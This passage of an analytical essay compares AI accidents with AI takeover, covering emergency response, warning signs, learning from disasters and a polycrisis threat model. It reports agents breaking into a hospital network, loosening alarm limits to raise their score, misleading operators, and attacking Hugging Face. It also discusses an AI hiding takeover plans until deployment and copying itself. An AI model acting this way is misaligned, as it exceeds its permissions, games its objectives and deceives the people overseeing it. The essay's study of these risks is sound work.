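Counting deaths also leaves out much of what people fear about takeover. An AI might seize control and keep people alive, perhaps because it needed their labour. Even if no one died, this would be a disaster, because people could no longer decide what happened to them.

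### Finding out, responding and recovering

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, examines what governments and companies should do when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Its definition of loss of control covers takeover and some accidents, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's network to finish a task. It fits other accidents badly. For example, the two agents that each reduced the cooling of a chemical reactor were doing permitted work, and nobody had lost control of either in the ordinary sense.

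The warning signs differ too. Somani and colleagues point to deception, self-preservation and the ability of an AI to copy itself without help, which are sensible things to look for in a system that might try to take over. But an agent that loosens a plant's alarm limits to improve its score may show none of them. The useful signs there would be more ordinary, such as overdue maintenance, a run of small unauthorised changes, or an alarm that has been silent for months.

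An AI that planned a takeover would have reason to hide its plan and to resist once people discovered it. An agent that causes an accident usually has no reason to fight its operators, so people can usually switch it off. It may still mislead them, as agents often did in the meltdown experiments. People also conceal accidents, as Soviet officials did after Sverdlovsk, so investigators can't rely on the agent's account or people's.

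Switching off the agent is of limited help after an accident, because it won't contain gas or a virus that has already been released, or make a rival government stand down. If the agent was running a hospital's drug supply, shutting it down could cause more deaths. After most accidents, the people who save lives will be ambulance crews, epidemiologists and repair teams, who can start work before anyone knows that an AI was involved.

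Stopping the AI, especially early, matters far more in a takeover than in an accident. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before people detect the danger. They found no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommend that developers agree on how to escalate an alarm and hold regular exercises, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

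A response threshold that depended on the AI's intentions would be hard to use, since OpenAI and METR still disagree about the intentions of the agents at Hugging Face. A better threshold would depend on what the agent can reach and what damage it has done. An unauthorised agent in a hospital network would then trigger the same first response whether it was confused, reckless or hostile.

Accidents and takeovers differ in how bad they can get. A chemical leak can kill thousands of people and an accidental nuclear war perhaps billions, but the survivors could try to rebuild, with no one hunting them. A successful takeover could kill anywhere from no one to everyone, but by definition people could not undo it.

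Limiting what an agent can reach and keeping a record of its actions that it can't alter help against both accidents and takeover. A relief valve or a slow release of new software works well against errors, but an AI trying to take over might behave perfectly until the release was complete. Somani and colleagues also want governments to help protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. That could stop a thief or an AI from setting up an unsupervised copy. It would not have stopped the purchasing agents that emptied the drug wholesalers, because those agents were running where their owners had put them.

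### Would accidents serve as warnings?

Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI kills a tenth of humanity. There is some precedent for this. After Three Mile Island, American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Two years after Bhopal, the United States passed a law that made companies tell local authorities which dangerous chemicals they held.

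Fear of an accident may also lead developers and governments to act before one happens. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues argued that developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash it would cause. The expert suggested that developers form an insurance company owned by its policyholders and use it to set minimum standards and check on one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, above the 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031 that their other answers imply.

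Warnings may come too late to protect against takeover, though. At 4% a year, the chance of no major event in the next five years is 82%. If AI becomes capable of takeover in that time, there will probably have been no warning. A higher accident rate would make a warning more likely, but more people would die.

The first accident could also be very large. In the heavy-tailed model, one event in ten kills more than 5,000 people if a is 0.5, and one in a hundred does if a is 1. Most first accidents would be smaller, so people would usually have some chance to learn from them before the worst happened.

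People may also learn the wrong lesson from an accident. An inquiry might blame the operator or a wrong setting, as Anthropic at first blamed the setup of its tests. A company might also fix only the immediate fault. OpenAI, for example, repaired the service that its agents had overloaded and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face. A fatal accident at a chemical plant would probably lead other chemical plants to become safer, but it is much less clear that anyone would test more carefully for an AI that hides its aims, since the accident would not have involved one.

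People can learn some of the same lessons from near misses, without the deaths, but near misses attract less attention and are easier to hide. This is a strong argument for the mandatory reporting that Somani and colleagues want governments to consider.

### Could accidents add up to a collapse?

The opposite view is that accidents could weaken society instead of alerting it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a catastrophe with no takeover, in which many separate harms make one another worse. The argument is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and accidents, and that together these will do much more damage than they would separately. On this argument, the total damage will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

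Bales assumes that no single group comes to dominate the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. If the argument works under those assumptions, a catastrophe could happen without a takeover.

It also requires AI to cause more accidental harm than whatever it replaces. Bales gives two ways this could happen. AI might make more errors than people but be cheap enough that companies use it anyway. Or it might make fewer errors but cause larger accidents, because it runs systems in which one failure causes the rest to fail. Suppose human operators cause two accidents a year that kill 100 people each, and agents would cause only one every ten years, with 5,000 deaths. Over ten years, the agents would cause one accident instead of 20, but two and a half times as many deaths. If that accident came in the tenth year, the agents might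 look like a great improvement until then.

The second part of the argument is easiest to believe when two failures draw on the same reserve, as when neighbouring hospitals lose their computers together and can't take one another's patients. Failures can also overlap in time. Suppose a region has five serious AI failures a year, each of which takes two months to repair. If they come at random, the chance that another begins before the last one is repaired is

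1 − e^(−5 × 2/12) ≈ 0.57

With repairs that take two weeks, it drops to about 17%.

The last part of the argument is the weakest. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately sets aside the ways AI might reduce the same harms. Societies have survived world wars and pandemics without permanent collapse. During COVID-19, governments, power grids and food supplies kept working in most countries. To cause permanent collapse, a series of accidents that each killed a few hundred people would have to damage something that people could not rebuild.

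Accidents could contribute to a larger crisis by pushing people into bad decisions. After a long blackout, a frightened government might give itself emergency powers and keep them, or blame a rival state. Bales worries most about extreme concentration of power and the gradual loss of human influence, and accidents could speed up both. If so, the danger would depend less on the number of deaths than on how long the disruption lasted and whether people trusted the official explanation. A country that could restore electricity and hospital services within days, and let independent investigators publish what went wrong, would have much less to fear from a series of accidents.
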